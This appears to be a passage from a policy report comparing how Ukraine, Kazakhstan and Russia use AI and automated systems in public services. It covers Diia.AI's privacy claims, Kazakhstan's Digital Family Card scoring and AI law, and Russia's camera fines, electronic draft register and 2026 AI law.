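Official accounts differ slightly on what data reaches Google. According to Komersant's *The Ministry of Digital Transformation has explained how to obtain certificates*, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine says that names and confidential information become encrypted codes before the model receives them, and that users have "complete anonymity". The ministry's *Diia.AI on mobile* promises only that personal data does not enter the public Gemini model. That would still allow a private copy of the model to process personal data in Google's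 cloud.

The ministry also asks users never to type passport numbers, bank card numbers or medical diagnoses into the chat. This is good advice, but users who follow it may still not have the anonymity they were promised. A person describing a shelled house or an injury may reveal who they are without typing any numbers, and replacing names with codes would not remove that information.

### The reported numbers

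Digital State, a government site, reported early on that more than 35,000 people had used Diia.AI and generated over 1,000 documents, or about one document for every 35 users. Most people probably came to ask a question or try it out, since the assistant could complete only one service. It could give guidance on at least 150 services by one official count and 200 by another.

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation later claimed that the assistant resolves over 95% of requests by itself. The claim appears in an advertisement for a course on AI for officials. The advertisement does not define "resolved", so a user who gives up after an unhelpful answer may count as a success. The ministry could publish stronger evidence, such as how often people who asked about a service went on to receive it.

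### Services before anyone asks

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation wants to build an "agentic state", in which software offers and carries out services before people request them. In the ministry's *Our goal is to launch AI in the Diia app* (2025), Dmytro Ovcharenko, technical director of its AI centre, said that someone registering as a sole trader, for example, would hear about available grants, and a new student about international programmes. He also noted that 20 services account for 70% of all requests in Diia, so automating those would cover most of the demand.

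The assistant has since moved to the mobile app, where it can also issue a certificate of a child's place of residence. It notifies users of traffic fines and sends a link to pay, according to Korabelov.info's *The state is switching to AI mode*. These services are much simpler than the word "agentic" suggests, because the rules for a certificate or a fine are fixed and the user still starts the request or makes the payment. Fine notices need more care than certificates because they make it easier to pay a wrong fine than to dispute it.

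Suggesting a grant does little harm, but people whose age or address is wrong in a register may get no suggestion and never learn what they missed. Watching registers for changes in people's lives is also a bigger step for the state than answering when someone asks.

The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes rules and technical foundations for AI agents that act on behalf of people and firms. These are meant to establish whether an agent has authority to act, who is responsible for it and how to trace what it did. Ukraine instead began by releasing a working assistant to the public, and its users will need to know the same things once the software does more than fetch documents.

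### Voluntary rules first

In October 2023 Ukraine's digital ministry published a roadmap for regulating AI in two stages. Companies would first get voluntary help, including a "sandbox" for testing products under supervision, a method for assessing effects on human rights, and codes of conduct. A law modelled on the EU's AI Act would come later. The ministry argued that firms needed time to prepare and that early restrictions could hold back a young industry. In late 2024 a group of technology companies, including Grammarly and MacPaw, signed a voluntary code.

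This order suits companies that want to sell in the EU, since they will have to meet its rules anyway. It suits government services less well, because people who distrust them cannot go to a competitor for an official income certificate. The same ministry also writes AI policy and runs Diia.AI, so any voluntary commitments would be ones it asked of itself. Ukraine's data protection act of 2010, which is binding but much older than assistants of this kind, protects people against automated decisions with legal consequences. Parliament's human rights commissioner supervises compliance with it.

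Martial law, which Ukraine imposed in February 2022, makes outside scrutiny harder. It bars national elections, so voters have had no chance to judge the government's digital programme at the polls. Early in the invasion the government closed registers and open data that journalists had relied on, because Russia could use them too. The government also needs to hide details of Diia's servers from attackers, but this secrecy prevents outsiders from confirming where users' data goes.

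Privacy advocates have long worried that a single app gives access to so many registers. The ministry usually replies that Diia stores no personal data and only displays what the registers hold, and in 2024 it published the app's source code. Both are safeguards against a leak from the app itself, but they do not address the concern about access, and the published code predates Diia.AI. The app's design also does not protect the registers, and in December 2024 a cyberattack on the justice ministry's registers put some Diia services out of action for weeks.

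Many Ukrainians had a more immediate fear, that Diia would deliver draft notices. Fedorov repeatedly promised that it would not, and the defence ministry built a separate app, Reserve+, for military records. The promise helped keep Diia popular during mobilisation, but it was a minister's political commitment. The assistant already sends people their traffic fines, so it could technically send them other notices.

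## Kazakhstan: a presidential AI programme and a national AI law

On 9 June 2026 Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, approved a strategy for the "total" introduction of AI by 2029. His administration already uses software to sort nearly every family in the country into one of five classes of need, and from January 2027 a family's class will affect some of the support it gets. Kazakhstan also has a general law on AI, whereas Ukraine has put off passing one and Russia has only drafted one.

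### Digital Qazaqstan

In a September 2025 speech quoted by the office of the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, Tokayev said that the country must become fully digital within three years and that any delay could have "the most serious consequences". A presidential plan published by Kazakhstan's State Revenue Committee turned the digital ministry into the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development and gave its head the rank of deputy prime minister. Zhaslan Madiyev holds the post.

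The Digital Qazaqstan strategy came into force with Decree No. 1311 (2026). The government justifies it as a way to raise productivity, strengthen technological sovereignty and improve living standards. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan has adopted the National Strategy "Digital Qazaqstan" until 2029* forecasts an extra 1.5 percentage points of economic growth a year. The government expects this growth to come from industry, mining, logistics and energy, so achieving it would not show whether benefits offices work any better.

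Technological sovereignty mostly means processing important data inside the country. A government overview from the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan cites Alem.Cloud, a national supercomputer that ranks 86th in the world. It runs on chips from the American company Nvidia, so Kazakhstan controls where the data is kept but depends on a foreign supplier for the hardware.

The government wants agencies to provide key services only "proactively", offering them before anyone applies. It also wants AI to take over routine work, and agencies to stop duplicating each other's functions and base decisions on data analysis, "minimizing the human factor and eliminating managerial errors". This treats officials mainly as a source of error, but they can also catch errors. Australia's Robodebt debts came from a wrong rule that staff could have caught if they had still been checking each case.

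The decree makes the heads of state bodies personally responsible for reaching the key targets and has the Presidential Administration, the president's own staff, check that they do. The decree also gave the government three months to write an action plan, which Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov approved on 26 August, as The Astana Times (2026) reported in *Can Kazakhstan's AI Strategy Deliver Both Growth and Smarter Governance?* By 2029 agencies must cut the time they take to provide public services and social support by at least half. According to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Government approves Action Plan to implement Digital Qazaqstan National Strategy through 2029*, the plan also provides for more automatic signing of documents and an "invisible" tax administration that does much of its work without involving the taxpayer.

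An agency could meet the time target by refusing people quickly and wrongly, so a head who is personally responsible for speed has a reason to cut checks that slow decisions, unless someone also counts the errors. In October Bektenov told officials to write the strategy's targets into the plans of every agency, region and state company by the end of the year. He wanted them to judge progress by those targets, not by the number of projects launched.

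### Assistants and agents

Kazakhstan's eGov GPT, which launched in April 2026, works much like Ukraine's Diia.AI, turning a request in ordinary words into a finished application. The Astana Times' *eGov GPT Expansion Advances Kazakhstan's Digital Government Push* (2026) reports that eGov GPT's 50 services account for about 30% of citizens' requests. Bektenov wants 150 services by the end of the year, which should cover about 70% of requests.

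The newspaper says that people had used the assistant more than 150,000 times by August, while the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Year of Digitalization and AI, Implementation of the Digital Qazaqstan Strategy* says that more than 150,000 citizens had used it. Both figures are modest compared with the 5.5 million or so requests that the eGov portal and app handle each year. Even if every use led to a request, 150,000 uses would be about 8% of four months' requests.

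A more ambitious project, AlemGPT, accepts spoken requests. Vice-Minister Dmitry Mun gave the example of a parent who asks to move a child to another school. The agent finds the options, fetches the data and asks the parent to confirm with a biometric check. In El.kz's *How 50 AI agents to transform the lives of Kazakhstanis by 2027* (2026), Mun said AlemGPT runs on a closed network with a domestic supercomputer and a language model that understands Kazakh. He expects it to lead a group of more than 50 agents.

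Astana Hub, a Kazakh technology park, had earlier reported that the ministry would develop 50 agents by the end of 2026 and use them to help about 7 million people. It also reported that people would be able to reach such assistants through ChatGPT as well as eGov. That would fit badly with the aim of sovereignty, because people would type their requests into an American company's service.

Agencies can build and test models on the national AI platform, which gives them computing power and data for a limited period. They also use AI in decisions about benefits. By August, AI had assessed living conditions in 99,000 social assistance cases and been used in 151,000 disability cases. The government did not explain whether the software read documents, recommended a result or made the decision. These uses deserve more scrutiny than the assistants, because a wrong assessment can leave a family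 without its income.

### How the Digital Family Card classes a household

The Digital Family Card is a state profile of each family that draws on about 30 government data systems. It has operated since January 2023 and covers 6.2 million families with about 20.6 million members. The labour ministry developed the scoring method with the United Nations Development Programme. The software places each family in class A (high welfare), B (well off), C (satisfactory), D (economically vulnerable) or E (economically and socially vulnerable), and recalculates the class every month.

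The current method uses 59 indicators of material welfare and adjusts the result for the family's circumstances. No single possession decides the class. The ministry described the main factors in Profit.kz's *Цифровая карта семьи* (2026):

| Area | Suggests wealth | Suggests need | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | More than three subsistence minimums per person | | Benefits, alimony, charity |
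| Property | Several homes, shops or pharmacies | No home, or a small flat | Homes due for demolition, small plots |
| Vehicles | Expensive cars, lorries and buses up to five years old | | Vehicles over 20 years old |
| Debt and savings | | A mortgage, long-overdue loans | Small debts, modest savings |
| Family members | | Disability, serious chronic illness | |

The subsistence minimum is about 50,000 tenge a month (roughly US$100). Income counts as a sign of wealth from about 150,000 tenge per person, three times the minimum, and as a sign of class A from about 350,000 tenge, seven times the minimum. The software also counts village houses as smaller than they are, because a large house in a village is worth less than the same house in a city.

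Suppose a couple with two children, one of them disabled, earn 560,000 tenge a month. That is 140,000 per person, too little to add any points for income. With invented points, their flat adds 10, a three-year-old lorry adds 25 and their mortgage subtracts 5, for a total of 30. A coefficient of 0.8 for the child's disability lowers this to 24. If classes D and E end at 20, the family is in class C. But the father sold the lorry last year and the buyer never registered it. Without the lorry, the score would be (10 − 5) × 0.8 = 4, and the family would count as vulnerable.

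In Telangana, a family could lose its ration card because of one wrongly recorded car. The Kazakh method is less sensitive to a wrong record, because each record is only one part of the total, but an error can still put a family in the wrong class.

### What the class decides

Officials use the card mainly to find people who qualify for help. When the data show that someone is entitled to a payment, the system texts them from the number 1414, and if they agree, software completes the application. Profit.kz's *Цифровая карта семьи помогает своевременно предоставлять меры социальной поддержки* (2026) reports more than 2 million messages and awards to more than 935,000 people, across 11 kinds of payment. This helps people who did not know that they qualified, and because the system asks for consent, a wrong offer does little harm.

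From 1 January 2027 the state will also use the method to vary some kinds of support, according to Lifenews.kz's *Комплексный подход* (2026). The ministry says the class matters only for payments that the law already ties to need. For those payments, a wrong class could then cause someone to lose money, not just miss a message.

The card also affects the poverty line. Targeted social assistance tops up a family's income per person to that line, which the government sets at 35% of median income, but no lower than 70% of the regional subsistence minimum (Government of Kazakhstan, *How TSA is calculated*). Since November 2024 the national statistics bureau has had an official method for calculating the median from the card's data. If the registers miss a lot of informal earnings, the calculated median will be too low and may lower the poverty line, although the 70% floor limits how far the line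 can fall.

People whom the rules exclude get no help even if the system finds them. A family whose income is 100 tenge above the line gets nothing. In 2022 Human Rights Watch criticised the programme's rigid means tests and errors in deciding who was eligible. UNICEF's representative, Arthur van Diesen, asked for a higher line and for the state to stop requiring pregnant women and mothers of young children to seek work.

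The pilot's database also had gaps. CABAR, a regional news outlet, reports in *Kazakhstan Changes The Social Welfare System. Will The Poor Live Better?* that it lacked children born before 2008, so a family with four children could appear to have three and miss the offer of support for large families. Migrants living without registration on the edges of big cities did not appear at all. If someone ignored three text messages, the system passed the case to local officials, which is a good safeguard, but only for people already identified from the data.

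The early results were also awkward for the government. The card placed 47% of families, or 9.1 million people, in the three lowest classes then in use, about nine times the official number of poor people. The official figure is based only on income, while the card also took account of conditions such as housing and health.

The agencies involved claim large gains. *Digital Family Card*, a page by the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), credits the card with helping more than 52,000 people out of poverty. Without a comparison with similar families outside the scheme, the card's effect cannot be separated from that of rising wages or benefits.

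*Digital Family Card*, a 2024 presentation by the state IT company NITEC, covers the queue for social housing. The system flagged 501,832 of the 632,730 people waiting, about four in five, because the data suggested they failed at least one criterion. The data also suggested that 379,936 vulnerable families who qualified were not in the queue. NITEC hoped to shorten the queue by more than 40%. If the data are right, the old queue was badly unfair, but NITEC did not say how many of the flagged people officials had checked individually.

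### How a family can object

A family that disputes its class can go to the labour ministry's regional office or the local social affairs office, where staff check the data and trace the source of the discrepancy (Lifenews.kz, *Как цифровая карта семьи определяет уровень благополучия*, 2026). The error must be corrected in the original register, which for the couple with the lorry is the vehicle register. Once the transport authority has updated it, the card picks up the change automatically and the next monthly run recalculates the class, without a new application.

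This route works well for correcting facts. BAQ.kz's *От А до E* gives the ministry's advice on a house due for demolition, a vehicle that no longer runs and a business that exists only on paper. A different authority handles each case, so a family with several outdated records may have to visit several offices and then wait for the next calculation. The advice does not cover someone who accepts the facts but thinks the method gives too little weight to, for example, the cost of caring for a sick parent.

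People do object when objecting is easy. Kazakhstan has moved enforcement inscriptions, which are notaries' orders to collect a debt without a court judgment, into the eGov app. Notaries have issued more than 2.5 million of these orders, and debtors have filed about 700,000 objections, or about 28 for every 100 orders. Some of those debtors surely owed the money, so this rate does not measure how many orders were wrong. A similar count for the Family Card would show whether families know their class and can contest it.

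### The AI law

Tokayev signed Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Law No. 230-VIII, on 17 November 2025, and it took effect 60 days after publication. The law covers systems with models that learn from experience and adapt. The Family Card probably falls outside it if, as the ministry's descriptions suggest, the card only adds up points under a written method. The AI ministry approves the criteria for deciding which systems the law covers.

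The law bans AI that:

- manipulates people into harmful decisions
- exploits weaknesses such as age, disability or poverty
- rates people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, "except in cases provided for by the laws"
- processes personal data illegally
- sorts people by biometric data to infer race, politics or religion in order to discriminate
- detects emotions without consent, with the same exception for cases provided for by law
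- produces or spreads content that other laws prohibit

The exceptions matter most for the state because it can write them. An ordinary statute could authorise an agency to score citizens by their behaviour, though the ban still stops agencies from doing so on their own initiative. If the labour ministry replaced the card's fixed points with a machine-learning model, it would probably need to rely on the exception.

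The law classes AI as minimal, medium or high risk according to what would happen if the system failed or stopped. That test suits a power grid better than welfare software, because it hardly captures the harm a system can do by running smoothly and making wrong decisions. If software that assesses housing for social assistance wrongly classed a thousand families as comfortable, it would do much more harm than if it crashed for a week and officials went back to visiting homes. The system's owner chooses its risk class, whereas under the EU's AI Act a supplier cannot opt out of the high-risk class for a benefits tool that profiles people.

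The law separately classifies AI systems by autonomy. In low-autonomy systems, a person always makes the final choice. In medium-autonomy systems, a person can correct or cancel the software's decision. In high-autonomy systems, nobody can, and the law leaves the conditions for such systems to other statutes.

Owners of AI systems must manage risks, update their risk analysis at least once a year, protect the system against failure and intrusion, and keep documents that reflect its effect on people's rights. If they find a risk that the system could do something on the banned list, they must act at once and may have to shut it down. Only owners who want a place on a published list of trusted high-risk systems need an audit. The auditor examines the training data and looks for banned functions, but the law does not require measuring how often the system is wrong.

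The law gives "users" rights to information. When AI helps to make a decision about a user, that user may learn how the processing works, what its consequences are and how to object. Users may also ask for an explanation of results that affect their rights, but the user agreement and commercial secrecy can limit the answer. Elsewhere the law defines a user as someone who uses the system for a task. This definition clearly covers a person typing into eGov GPT, but it may not cover a family whose living conditions an official has assessed with AI, because the official is the one using the system.

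The AI law refers to the legislation on personal data for decisions that software makes alone. The Digital Code, adopted on 9 January 2026 (Republic of Kazakhstan, 2026), adds rights to have personal data deleted or anonymised and to restrict its processing (Kazakhstan Today, 2025). Restricting the processing could help someone during a dispute, but it does not give them an award they were wrongly refused. The Code also allows the state to run digital systems only for purposes such as public functions, services and security.

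State bodies must give the operator of the national AI platform access to their data and assemble datasets for training. "Special state bodies", meaning the security and intelligence services, are exempt from both duties, but the law's bans still apply to them. A security service that wants to classify people would more likely rely on the exceptions to those bans than on this exemption.

The AI law itself sets no fines. Anyone who breaks it is liable under other laws, and people harmed by an AI system claim compensation under the Civil Code.

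### The case for central coordination

Tokayev argues that AI policy should be run from the top because agencies acting separately have built systems that do not work together. In March 2026 he said that more than 90% of services were online but agencies had not integrated their systems (Usmanova, 2026, *Kazakhstan's president orders acceleration of state digitalization*). Since the start of 2026 the government has banned new state systems outside QazTech, a common platform that it says shortens development from years to weeks.

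Kazakhstanskaya Pravda (2026) reported that Bektenov also gave the AI ministry two months to review digital projects and merge duplicates, so that the budget would not pay for the same function several times. The case for this is strong, because merging them would save money and spare citizens from carrying certificates from one office to another.

Estonia, however, connects its registers without collecting all the data in one place, while NITEC describes a "data lake" that gathers data from more than 100 state databases and has tools for removing personal details. Central storage makes analysis such as that behind the Family Card easier, but it also spreads errors in records further and makes leaks more damaging. The need for common systems also doesn't explain why the ministry that builds them should supervise them.

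### Who supervises the state

The AI law gives Madiyev's ministry "strategic, regulatory, implementation, control and supervisory functions", so the ministry promotes AI, writes the rules, decides which software counts as AI and supervises compliance. Madiyev also coordinates the strategy, which sets targets for AI adoption. If his ministry stopped a faulty benefits tool, it could delay results for which he and other agency heads answer to the president. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Implementation of Presidential Instructions* describes a Digital Headquarters above the ministry, chaired by the prime minister. All of these bodies belong to the executive.

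In January 2023 members of parliament sent the government a formal inquiry about the Family Card. They called it a breakthrough, said that about half of all families needed help from at least two or three services, and complained that neither existing law nor the draft Social Code provided properly for this need. Yerlan Smailov of the People's Party objected that the draft code did not deal with growing inequality or show how many people were poor. These deputies cited the card to press for more help but did not examine how its scoring worked.

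People can sue over a refusal, but few seem to use administrative procedure, which is meant for disputes with the authorities. Government for Citizens, the state corporation that runs the public service centres, counted 2,316 court cases on social security in 2024–2025, down from 2,913 in the previous two years. It classified only two of the recent cases as administrative. The figures cover one corporation, which brought some of the cases itself, and do not separate disputes that involved software, so they do not show that people are satisfied.

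The human rights ombudsman can take complaints and the state auditors can examine spending, but neither appears to have published a review of the Family Card or of AI in benefit decisions. A review could sensibly start with the 501,832 people whom the data marked as ineligible for the housing queue.

Citizens may soon be able to see and control how the state uses their data through a service called "Personal Data Access Control", which the action plan connects to government systems. The new Constitution, which voters approved in a referendum in March 2026, also protects personal data. As in Estonia, a record of who looked at a file would not by itself explain a score.

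There is little independent reporting. CABAR's article on the card's early faults drew partly on what officials had admitted when they presented the project, and Kazakh news sites have since mostly repeated the ministry's explanations. Marabai, in *This country's AI-driven government overhaul is starting to pay off*, reports officials' claim of almost €2 billion in returns on digital government projects, but Euronews published the article as partner content. The article also reports that the state has digitised 57% of its data, which officials call enough for large-scale use of AI. That figure is less encouraging for the plan to offer people services without their having to apply, since a family whose circumstances are in the other 43% is still safer applying in person.

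## Russia: national AI targets, automated penalties and the draft AI law

In March 2026 Russia's digital ministry published a draft AI law that would have given people notice of automated decisions and a way to appeal them. Four months later parliament passed a much narrower law. It lacks even the rights to information that Kazakhstan's AI law gives to "users". By then Russian traffic police had been issuing fines from camera images for years, and a newer register can stop a young man from leaving the country because he has not answered a summons. Both systems apply fixed rules, so even the March draft might not have covered them.

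### Efficiency, better services and independence

President Vladimir Putin approved Russia's national AI strategy, which runs to 2030, in October 2019 and revised it by decree in February 2024. The strategy promises better planning, forecasting and management decisions, less routine work, and a preference for Russian technology. The revision set numerical targets for 2030, including that 80% of citizens should trust AI, up from 55% in 2022, and that 95% of priority sectors should score high on an index of AI readiness, up from 12%. The trust target is odd because a government can raise public trust in AI without making AI systems more trustworthy.

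The national project on the data economy, which began in 2025, pays for much of this. Its aims for public services come from a presidential decree of May 2024. By 2030 the state should provide 99% of its most used services electronically, and software should support decisions in at least 100 of them.

Independence from foreign suppliers has become the most prominent justification since many Western technology companies left Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. At a conference on 26 November 2026, Putin warned of a repeat of the time when "a 'button' is pressed on us and everything stops working altogether", according to TASS's *IN BRIEF*. He also argued that a model trained on foreign values passes them on to its users. The risk of being cut off is serious for any office that relies on foreign software, but it does not show that a Russian model will handle a benefit claim correctly.

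Most of the evidence that AI has made the government more efficient comes from the government itself. Dmitry Grigorenko, the deputy prime minister who runs the government's staff office, said in October 2026 that efficiency had risen by "double-digit" percentages wherever the office had introduced AI. CNews (2026), a Russian technology news site, reports that the office built about 40 services in a year on models from Sberbank and Yandex. Grigorenko gave no figures for individual services and said his staff were still assessing the services' efficiency to set priorities. He also said that employees did not want to ask a separate AI tool to draft minutes or check a document, and that some had begun to wonder whether the office still needed them.

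### Targets for every agency

For several years the government has ranked federal agencies by their progress in digital transformation, and each agency's 2026 programme requires it to introduce AI. A draft national plan for 2027–2030 would extend this. According to the business newspaper Kommersant (2026), the plan contains more than 170 indicators in 16 sectors, including public administration. Thirty-two agencies would be responsible for results in their own offices and in the industries they oversee, and officials would track progress online. Some regional indicators would be compulsory and others voluntary.

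Alexei Efremov, a researcher at the Presidential Academy, which trains civil servants, told the newspaper that poorer regions might find the compulsory targets out of reach and meet them only on paper. Lyudmila Bogatyreva, who heads the IT department of the agency Polylog, feared that officials would build systems as a formality. Grigorenko's answer is to measure real effects. Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026), the government's newspaper, reported that in July he named growth in profit and revenue and lower costs. A benefits office makes no profit, so only lower costs would apply to it. He did not mention wrong decisions or complaints, so the risk is the same as with Kazakhstan's speed targets.

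Control is also moving to the centre. Putin created a presidential commission on AI in February 2026, and in November the government was about to consider having the digital ministry coordinate all work on introducing AI, CNews reports.

### Experiments under changed rules

An experimental legal regime lets selected participants work under changed rules in a given place for a limited time. Federal Law No. 123-FZ of April 2020 set up Russia's first such regime for AI, in Moscow, for five years from 1 July 2020. Companies and sole traders could apply to join a register kept by the city.

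The Moscow regime's main exemption let participants process anonymised personal data, including health data, without consent. Russian law counts data as anonymised if nobody can tell whose they are without additional information, so anyone who holds that information can identify the people concerned. The city could also set the terms on which owners of surveillance cameras passed images to public bodies.

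The experiment ended in 2025, but a national scheme now uses part of the idea. Under Federal Law No. 233-FZ of 2024, the digital ministry can require organisations to anonymise personal data and hand them over for shared datasets.

A second law, No. 258-FZ of July 2020, allows such regimes across Russia and for many technologies. For each one, the government approves a programme that states which rules participants may ignore and what they must do instead. Driverless lorries on the motorway between Moscow and St Petersburg run under one of these programmes, because ordinary traffic rules assume that a driver is at the wheel. Since 2024 participants have had to insure against harm caused by AI, and a commission investigates when harm occurs.

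Until 2026 an applicant for an experimental legal regime had to show that an existing rule stood in the way. Parliament removed that condition in June and extended the maximum term from three years to five, according to Sostav (2026), a Russian marketing news site. Maxim Topilin, who chairs the Duma's economic policy committee, gave the example of driverless vehicles at airports, for which no settled rules exist yet. In such a case an experiment may add protection, because the programme would supply rules. But five years is a long trial for a system that deals with the public, and Moscow's regime shows that a temporary exception can continue in another form after its term ends.

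### A camera fine from detection to appeal

A traffic camera measures a car's speed and photographs its number plate. Software looks up the plate in the vehicle register and drafts a decision against the registered owner, regardless of who was driving. Under Russia's Code of Administrative Offences, the police do not have to draw up a formal report or hear from the owner first. An official signs the decision electronically, and the authority must send it within three days by registered post or through the state services portal, Gosuslugi.

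Since January 2025, driving between 20 and 40 km/h over the limit has carried a fixed fine of 750 roubles (about US$10). Owners who pay within 30 days of the decision get a 25% discount, reducing the fine to 562.50 roubles.

The owner can appeal online to a senior official or a court within ten days of receiving the decision. The code normally presumes a person innocent until the authority proves otherwise, but it makes an exception for traffic offences recorded by automatic cameras. An owner who was not driving has to prove that someone else had the car, for example with a rental contract or the other driver's statement. An owner who appeals can also lose the discount, because the 30-day discount period runs from the date of the decision.

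This arrangement works tolerably unless the register still lists a previous owner or the camera makes a mistake. In 2016 a Moscow driver was fined because his car's shadow had crossed a solid line, and the authorities cancelled the fine after the case reached the press. An official had signed it, but with well over 100 million camera fines a year across the country, officials can hardly study each photograph. China's penalty law at least requires a legal and technical review of the equipment before authorities rely on it.

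### From a missed summons to a travel ban

The military register can do far more harm than a camera fine. Federal Law No. 127-FZ of April 2023 created a single electronic register of people liable for military service, using records from the tax service, the interior ministry, health authorities, universities and others. People can check a second register, which lists summonses, online. The stated aim was to keep accurate records and stop people from avoiding the draft by not opening the door when the papers were delivered.

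The enlistment office still issues a paper summons, but it also sends an electronic copy to the person's Gosuslugi account and posts an entry in the register of summonses. If nobody delivers the summons another way, the law treats it as delivered seven days after that entry appears, even if the person has not seen it.

Suppose an office posts a summons on 1 October telling a 22-year-old to appear on 20 October. The letter goes to a flat he left last year, and he has no Gosuslugi account.

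1. On 8 October the law treats the summons as delivered, and he may no longer leave Russia.
2. On 20 October he fails to appear, because he does not know that he has to.
3. On 9 November, 20 days later, further restrictions begin. He cannot register a car, a home or a business, drive, or take out a loan.

The restrictions end about a day after he reports to the enlistment office, so they serve to pressure him into reporting rather than to punish a proven offence. No court considers the case beforehand, and he may well first learn of the travel ban at the airport.

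A man summoned by the enlistment office can ask it to correct a wrong record, show that he had a valid reason for not appearing, such as serious illness, or complain to a higher military office or a court. A judge can suspend the restrictions while the case is pending if the man requests it. Arguing that he never saw the summons is much harder, because the law treats an entry in the register as sufficient notice. The quickest way to get the restrictions lifted is to appear at the enlistment office, where he may be drafted.

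The authorities first introduced the system in Ryazan, Sakhalin and Mari El in 2024, and were also using electronic summonses in Moscow by the autumn of 2025. No official count of mistaken travel bans appears to be public. Wrong addresses and unrecorded exemptions are likely to cause errors, as outdated records did for families in Telangana, and the penalties take effect before anyone checks. Russia sends draft notices through its state services portal, among other channels, whereas Ukraine's digital minister promised that they would not come through Diia.

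### The limit on solely automated decisions

Article 16 of Russia's personal data law limits solely automated decisions in much the same way as Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation. The exceptions are written consent and federal laws that also set out measures to protect the person. The organisation must explain how it reaches the decision and its possible consequences, give the person a chance to object, and answer any objection within 30 days.

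Neither penalty clearly falls under the ban. An official signs each camera fine, so the authorities can say that the decision is not solely automated. A federal law authorises the restrictions that follow a missed summons, so the second exception probably applies, though a right to complain after the restrictions begin may not amount to protection. The EU's highest court has held that a score can be an automated decision if others rely heavily on it. Article 16 has no comparably explicit rule about an official who always signs. Roskomnadzor, the regulator that supervises the law, is subordinate to the digital ministry, which promotes AI in government.

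### Facial recognition and the Glukhin judgment

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist then facing prison for taking part in peaceful protests. Police found pictures of the journey on a public Telegram channel, identified him, and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for not notifying the authorities of a one-person demonstration that used a "quickly assembled object".

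Glukhin argued that the police had used facial recognition, first to identify him from the pictures and then to find him in the metro. He could not prove it, since Russian law did not require the police to record their use of the technology or tell him about it. In Glukhin v. Russia (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted his account because nothing else explained how the police had identified him so quickly and the government had not explicitly denied using the technology. The court found violations of his rights to private life and free expression, holding that the use of such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester who had endangered nobody could not be necessary in a democratic society. It awarded him €9,800 in damages, plus costs.

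Its reasoning about evidence matters beyond this case, because people could almost never win if they had to prove that the police had used a system the police keep secret.

The judgment binds Russia in international law. Russia stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights on 16 September 2022, but the court kept jurisdiction over events before that date, and a state must still carry out judgments on them. In practice, Russia does not comply. A Russian law of June 2022 bars the enforcement of any judgment that became final after 15 March 2022, so Russian courts will not apply the ruling in Glukhin's favour. The Council of Europe, which oversees compliance, can keep asking Russia to comply, but it has already used its heaviest sanction by expelling Russia.

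### What the March draft offered

In February 2026 Grigorenko's office called its plans for AI regulation "flexible". Limits would apply mainly where mistakes do most harm, in health care, education, the courts and public safety, according to Business Magazine's *Russian Government to Introduce Soft Regulation for Artificial Intelligence Market* (2026). When the digital ministry published its draft on 18 March, Grigorenko said that the duties would depend on how much a system affects people's lives, and that public administration would face stricter rules than business, according to Sostav.

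According to the law firm KKMP (2026), the draft law would allow state information systems to use only "trusted" models from an official register. To be listed, a model would need security clearance from two agencies, including the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. It would also have to process its data only in Russia and meet quality standards for its sector.

The draft also gave people rights against the state:

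- Whoever made an "autonomous" decision affecting a person's rights had to tell that person.
- In cases chosen by the government, a person could refuse AI and get the service another way.
- People could appeal, before going to court, against decisions and actions that public bodies took with the help of AI.
- They could claim compensation for harm from unlawful use of AI.

The right of appeal was broader than the duty to notify. If software recommended refusing a housing subsidy and an official signed the refusal, the applicant could apparently have appealed because software was involved, but nobody would have had to tell them it was. The right to refuse AI was also unfinished. Kommersant noted that an earlier text included no mechanism for it.

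The largest gap was the exemption for defence, state security, law enforcement and emergencies. It would have covered the police's facial recognition and almost certainly the military register, so people could have used the new rights against a housing office but not against the authorities that can detain or conscript them. The exemption was also hard to reconcile with February's promise to regulate AI in public safety.

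### What parliament passed

Companies warned that the rules would make introducing AI 20–40% more expensive and would burden small firms most, according to Rusbase (2026), a Russian business site. CNews reported that developers and operators objected to being liable for what a model tells its users. The presidential council on civil legislation also criticised the draft (Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). These reported complaints did not focus on the rights of people dealing with officials, but the government removed far more than the business provisions when it rewrote the bill in June.

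The bill's new title referred to support for AI development. The State Duma, the lower house, received the bill on 25 June and gave it its second and third readings on 8 July. Putin signed it into law as Federal Law No. 243-FZ, which was published on 26 July, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). The law covers only large foundation models, meaning general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts). Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) explains that the provisions on trusted models and the detailed rules on liability were removed.

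| | March draft | Law of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI generally, except in defence, security, law enforcement and emergencies | Large foundation models |
| AI in state systems | Only models on the trusted register | The government may decide where only "sovereign" or "national" models are allowed |
| Notice of autonomous decisions | Required | None reported |
| Refusing AI | In cases the government lists | None reported |
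| Appeal before going to court | Against public bodies' use of AI | None reported |

A sovereign model is one that a Russian company has developed at every stage, while a national model may build on foreign open-source components. Both must keep their data in Russia and conform to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Systems already in use have until September 2032 to adapt, provided they process data in Russia. The law contains no general ban on foreign models. In September Grigorenko said that public administration, elections, security and education should give priority to Russian AI by default. A source told Kommersant that officials plan to do this through procurement rules.

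The few companies able to build such models will benefit most. Shermet Kurbanov, a lawyer at SL Legal, named Sberbank and Yandex in comments to Rusbase. Other lawyers asked who would be responsible for leaks of personal data. Elena Butaeva, who teaches law at the Baltic Federal University in Kaliningrad, noted in Rossiyskaya Gazeta that the bill had lost eight substantial articles and no longer mentioned users. She accepted AI for monitoring and for processing large amounts of data, but asked why taxpayers would need officials if it answered citizens' letters or prepared decisions for a local administration. That objection goes too far, because an official who checks a drafted reply is still doing the job. Her point about users is stronger, because the law gives people who receive a decision no new way to find out about the software.

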